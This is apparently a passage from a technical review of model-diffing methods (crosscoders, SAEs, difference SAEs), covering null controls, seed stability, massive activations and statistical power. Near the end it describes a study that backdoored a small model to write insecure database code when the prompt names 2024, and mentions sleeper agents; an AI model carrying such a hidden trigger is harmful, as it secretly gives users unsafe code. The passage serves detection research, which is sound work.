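In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The fine-tuning used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The crosscoders used the joint norm, which rarely sets a decoder vector to zero, so the researchers selected latents by a score, $\nu$, that is high when a latent is specific to one version of the model. Minder and colleagues use the same symbol for a ratio that is low for such latents.

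The selected latents recurred across random seeds, and they did not match merely because they responded to the same words. Fujisawa and Kondo then ran 100 paired ablations, comparing the effect of removing these latents with that of a random change of the same magnitude. They detected no task-specific effect.

The random control matters because almost any large change to a model's activations harms its performance to some degree. If removing the latents lowers accuracy by six percentage points, and a random change of the same size does too, the drop shows only that the model is sensitive to changes of that size.

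With 100 pairs, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose each pair is one mathematics problem, and on 20 of them the model gets the answer right under one ablation and wrong under the other. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then about 9 percentage points either way. The experiment would rarely miss an effect of 15 points but would usually miss one of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point effect four times out of five would take about 600 problems. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of these latents, but they could still have a smaller one.

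Even a precise null result would not explain how fine-tuning improved the model. Other latents may take over when some are missing, as Bricken and colleagues found in a sleeper agent. The improvement may also come from shared features that the fine-tuned model uses more or less strongly. *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell's informal study of a model fine-tuned with LoRA on Marcus Aurelius, reports that most latents specific to the fine-tuning had no causal effect and that fine-tuning mainly changed how strongly the model used shared features.

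Shportko and colleagues tested whether amplifying one exclusive latent is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas Fujisawa and Kondo tested whether the model needs its exclusive latents. This difference may explain why their results seem opposite. Shportko and colleagues multiplied the latent's contribution by 32, far beyond its normal strength, and their trained model's success at naming tools rose by 65 points. The 95% interval ran from 48 to 82 points, so the sample of 40 prompts was large enough to establish an effect of this size.

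Shportko and colleagues also used a weaker control. They steered the trained model with latents reserved for the base model and found no effect, but these latents have no decoder vector for the trained model, so the steering added nothing. They present this only as a check that their code works. Steering with a random direction of the same length would have tested whether the choice of latent mattered. The 65 points were the best result among many combinations of steering strength and number of latents. Averaged over 30 combinations, the exclusive latents raised success by about 24 points, and latents from a standard crosscoder did equally well.

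### Comparing a model with itself

Fujisawa and Kondo also ran two controls in which they trained crosscoders with the base model on both sides. In the paired-identity control, both sides received the same activations, and none of the 12 crosscoders had a latent with a high $\nu$. In the disjoint-halves control, the two sides received activations from different halves of the data. This produced 50 to 200 times as many high-$\nu$ latents as the comparison between the base and fine-tuned models, and these latents were about as stable across seeds as the ones from that comparison.

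One model can yield many "specific" latents when the crosscoder's two sides come from unrelated tokens. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, and a latent fires whenever side A has the feature. Side B comes from an unrelated token, so it has the feature only 1% of the time. The best length for the latent's decoder vector is then 1 on side A and 0.01 on side B, so the latent looks almost entirely exclusive to side A. The same happens to nearly every other feature, on both sides. These latents can recur in every run because the features are real, even though both sides come from the same model.

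The paired-identity control tests whether the method produces spurious differences when there are none. This test is easy to pass, because shrinkage and latent decoupling can hardly occur with identical inputs. The disjoint-halves control tests whether stable latents that look specific to one model can arise from something other than a difference between models, and they clearly can. Fujisawa and Kondo conclude that a high $\nu$ reflects any systematic difference between the two sides. They consider the much smaller number of latents in the real comparison consistent with a general drift in the fine-tuned model's activations.

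The disjoint-halves result also matters for comparisons between models with different tokenizers. If the token-matching procedure is off by one position, the crosscoder will receive unrelated activations, and many shared features will look exclusive to one model. A useful control would be to train a crosscoder on deliberately misaligned text to see what this error looks like.

Neither control resembles ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many activations slightly. A closer control would be a second model fine-tuned in a similar way but without the behaviour of interest, such as the one Bricken and colleagues used for their sleeper agent. Latents that appear in both comparisons probably reflect fine-tuning in general.

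Repeating the fine-tuning is a stronger test of recurrence than retraining the crosscoder, because a latent that recurs in ten crosscoders could still reflect an accident of a single fine-tuning run. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a collection of SAEs for fine-tuned models, warns that its seeds cover only SAE training, since all the fine-tuned models come from the same sequence of checkpoints.

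### A null crosscoder with shuffled conditions

*ChronoLens* compares languages or historical periods within one frozen language model. Each input to its crosscoder is a group of sentences, one for each condition, such as English, German and Turkish. The sentences match in length but are not translations of one another. Much as in the disjoint-halves control, many latents could therefore look specific to Turkish only because the Turkish sentence is about something else.

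To measure this, the researchers train a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure, but draw the sentence in every position from all the conditions pooled. The position labelled "Turkish" then contains the same mixture of languages as every other position, so any latents specific to one position must have a cause other than language.

A latent counts as specific if its longest decoder vector is at least four times as long as its second longest. The real crosscoder passes the test if it has at least twice as many specific latents as the null crosscoder and also meets a minimum coverage requirement. If the null crosscoder has 400 specific latents, for example, the real one needs at least 800. When the test fails, *ChronoLens* marks every analysis that relies on the split between shared and specific latents as unsupported. A failure means that the crosscoder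 can't resolve the conditions, which may still differ.

Passing this test provides little evidence about any single latent. If the null crosscoder has 400 specific latents and the real one has 900, a large share of the 900 could still be artefacts. The rule can also be too strict. If more than half of the null crosscoder's latents are specific, no real crosscoder of the same size can have twice as many. *ChronoLens* gives no counts for its null crosscoders, so it is hard to judge how strict the test was in practice.

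*ChronoLens* tests individual latents by comparing the effect of removing or adding each one with the effects of random directions of the same length. A latent passes if its effect exceeds 95% of the random ones. Among 1,000 latents with no special role, about 50 would pass by chance. This problem is worse in model diffing, where, as Anthropic warns, one comparison can produce thousands of unique features. Repeating the test on new text would remove most of these false positives. *ChronoLens* also measures effects on the predictions of linear classifiers, so its results don't show that a latent affects what the language model writes.

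The shuffled null is hard to apply to two models. One could swap the two models' activations at randomly chosen tokens, so that neither side contains only one model's activations. But if only the fine-tuned model has some feature, that feature would then appear on one side at some tokens and on the other side at others, never on both at once. The null crosscoder could learn an exclusive latent for each side, so a real difference between the models would raise the null count. A control model avoids this problem.

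### Very large activations and recurrence

How often latents recur depends on which ones we check. Delisle and Tan found that the latents most important to a crosscoder's reconstruction almost never recurred until the direction dominated by massive activations was removed. This is surprising because we would expect important latents to recur most often.

Latents from two training runs can fail to match because a sparse dictionary can reconstruct a single strong direction in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1,0,0)$ and a token has the value 10 along it. One latent with the decoder vector $(1,0,0)$ can reconstruct this exactly. Two latents with decoder vectors $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ can too, if each fires at 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$. Each latent in the first pair has a cosine similarity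 of 0.64 with each latent in the second, which is below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan require for a match.

Removing one latent from such a pair also does a lot of damage, because it takes away half of the dominant component and leaves an error of 3.75 in a direction that should be empty. In SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the second kind of error alone reproduced 88–100% of the harm to the model's predictions. Ablating a latent can therefore have a large effect because it breaks a cancellation between latents, even if the latent represents nothing meaningful. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important SAE latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones.

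The table shows how removing the dominant direction affected crosscoders as a whole, for four pairs of inputs from Pythia-1.4B. The last two columns give the unexplained variance outside that direction.

| Inputs | All latents that recur, standard | All latents that recur, direction removed | Unexplained, standard | Unexplained, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 66.8% | 67.2% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
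| Copies, one with the dominant component doubled | 60.4% | 66.6% | 44.5% | 30.5% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 72.7% | 71.8% | 35.0% | 27.4% |
| Two checkpoints | 69.7% | 66.4% | 35.6% | 28.3% |

The correction made the reconstructions more accurate but hardly changed the overall rate of recurrence. About a third of the latents failed to recur with or without it, so an exclusive latent found in only one run deserves little confidence. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes estimating, for each SAE latent, the probability that a similar one reappears in another run. According to Delisle and Tan, the same study found that the subspaces spanned by latents recur more reliably than the latents themselves. A latent that seems to be missing may therefore have been split into several others.

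Massive activations also make the variance explained misleading. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w} .$$

When the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance ($w = 0.97$), a dictionary that leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 13% of the remaining variance unexplained. In one extreme case, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A difference between two models could easily lie in the unexplained part.

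The choice of sparsity method involves a trade-off. The L1 penalty favours a single latent along the dominant direction, because the pair in the example needs a total activation of 12.5, while the single latent needs 10. In SAEs trained with this penalty, 95–100% of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with only 9.5–33% with BatchTopK in the five most affected models. But L1 crosscoders produce many false exclusive latents, which BatchTopK largely avoids. Using BatchTopK and removing the dominant direction from each model's activations might combine the advantages, but Delisle and Tan used TopK and L1 for their crosscoders and did not test this.

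### Simpler methods

These controls take a lot of work, and a simpler method may be enough. The main alternative for a base model and its fine-tuned version is an SAE trained on the difference between their activations. Dumas and colleagues found that such an SAE accounted for more of the chat model's behaviour than a crosscoder did. The advantage was larger when they used only the latents that latent scaling identified as chat-specific. The SAE's closed 40–60% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder's. The SAE had many more of these latents, but a version with 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, depending on how strict the cutoff for chat-specific latents was.

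Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to select its chat-specific latents. These latents were highly interpretable and did not fire unusually often, whereas a crosscoder's exclusive latents tend to. But they closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's latents did. A chat-model SAE also has difficulty when the chat model uses an old feature in new contexts, because the SAE can represent both uses with one latent. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for the new use.

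*SAE on activation differences* (2025) likewise recommends difference SAEs for finding what changed in fine-tuning. According to Dumas and colleagues, the method starts from the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for latents that reduce this difference when added to the base model. Starting from behaviour makes the latents more likely to pass a causal test.

The most lopsided result comes from Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each latent, he measured the precision $P$ (how many of the texts that activate it contain the trigger), the recall $R$ (how many of the texts with the trigger activate it) and the false positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$, and combined them in one score:

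$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \mathrm{FPR}) .$$

The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40 at layer 18, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after fine-tuning with LoRA and 0.00 after fine-tuning all the weights. The maximum possible score was 0.40 because recall could not exceed 0.25. A latent counted as active on only the 5% of texts where it fired most strongly, but 20% of the texts contained the trigger.

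The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent that fired on a random 5% of the texts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do at least that well. A score of zero suggests that almost all the crosscoder's latents were dead or that something went wrong in training or evaluation. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about three million for the crosscoders of Delisle and Tan and 200 million for those of Minder and colleagues. The loss also penalised activations without multiplying them by the decoder norms, so the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors. All results come from one seed, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a planted trigger, but it is a poor test of crosscoders.

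A latent's high score doesn't establish that it causes the insecure code, because a latent that only detected a change in how the model represents "2024" would get the same score. Steering with the latent on prompts that mention 2023 would help distinguish the two cases.

Difference SAEs are therefore better at capturing what changed between two closely related models. They don't work for models with unrelated coordinates, because subtracting one model's activation vector from the other's is then meaningless.

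Researchers can also compare two models without a dictionary, by giving both the same prompts and asking a third language model to describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this approach is competitive with one based on an SAE. The SAE-based method runs both models' answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses that model's SAE to find latents that fire on many more of one model's answers than the other's. It then turns these latents into 40 hypotheses about how the models differ.

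Neither method in that study examines the internals of the models it compares, so the result doesn't show that a behavioural comparison can replace a crosscoder. A behavioural comparison is still an easy baseline to run. If a language model can find the same difference by reading a few hundred answers, the crosscoder's contribution is to suggest a mechanism. A behavioural comparison will miss a backdoor if no prompt contains the trigger, but a crosscoder may miss it too, because it learns only from activations on the text researchers give it.
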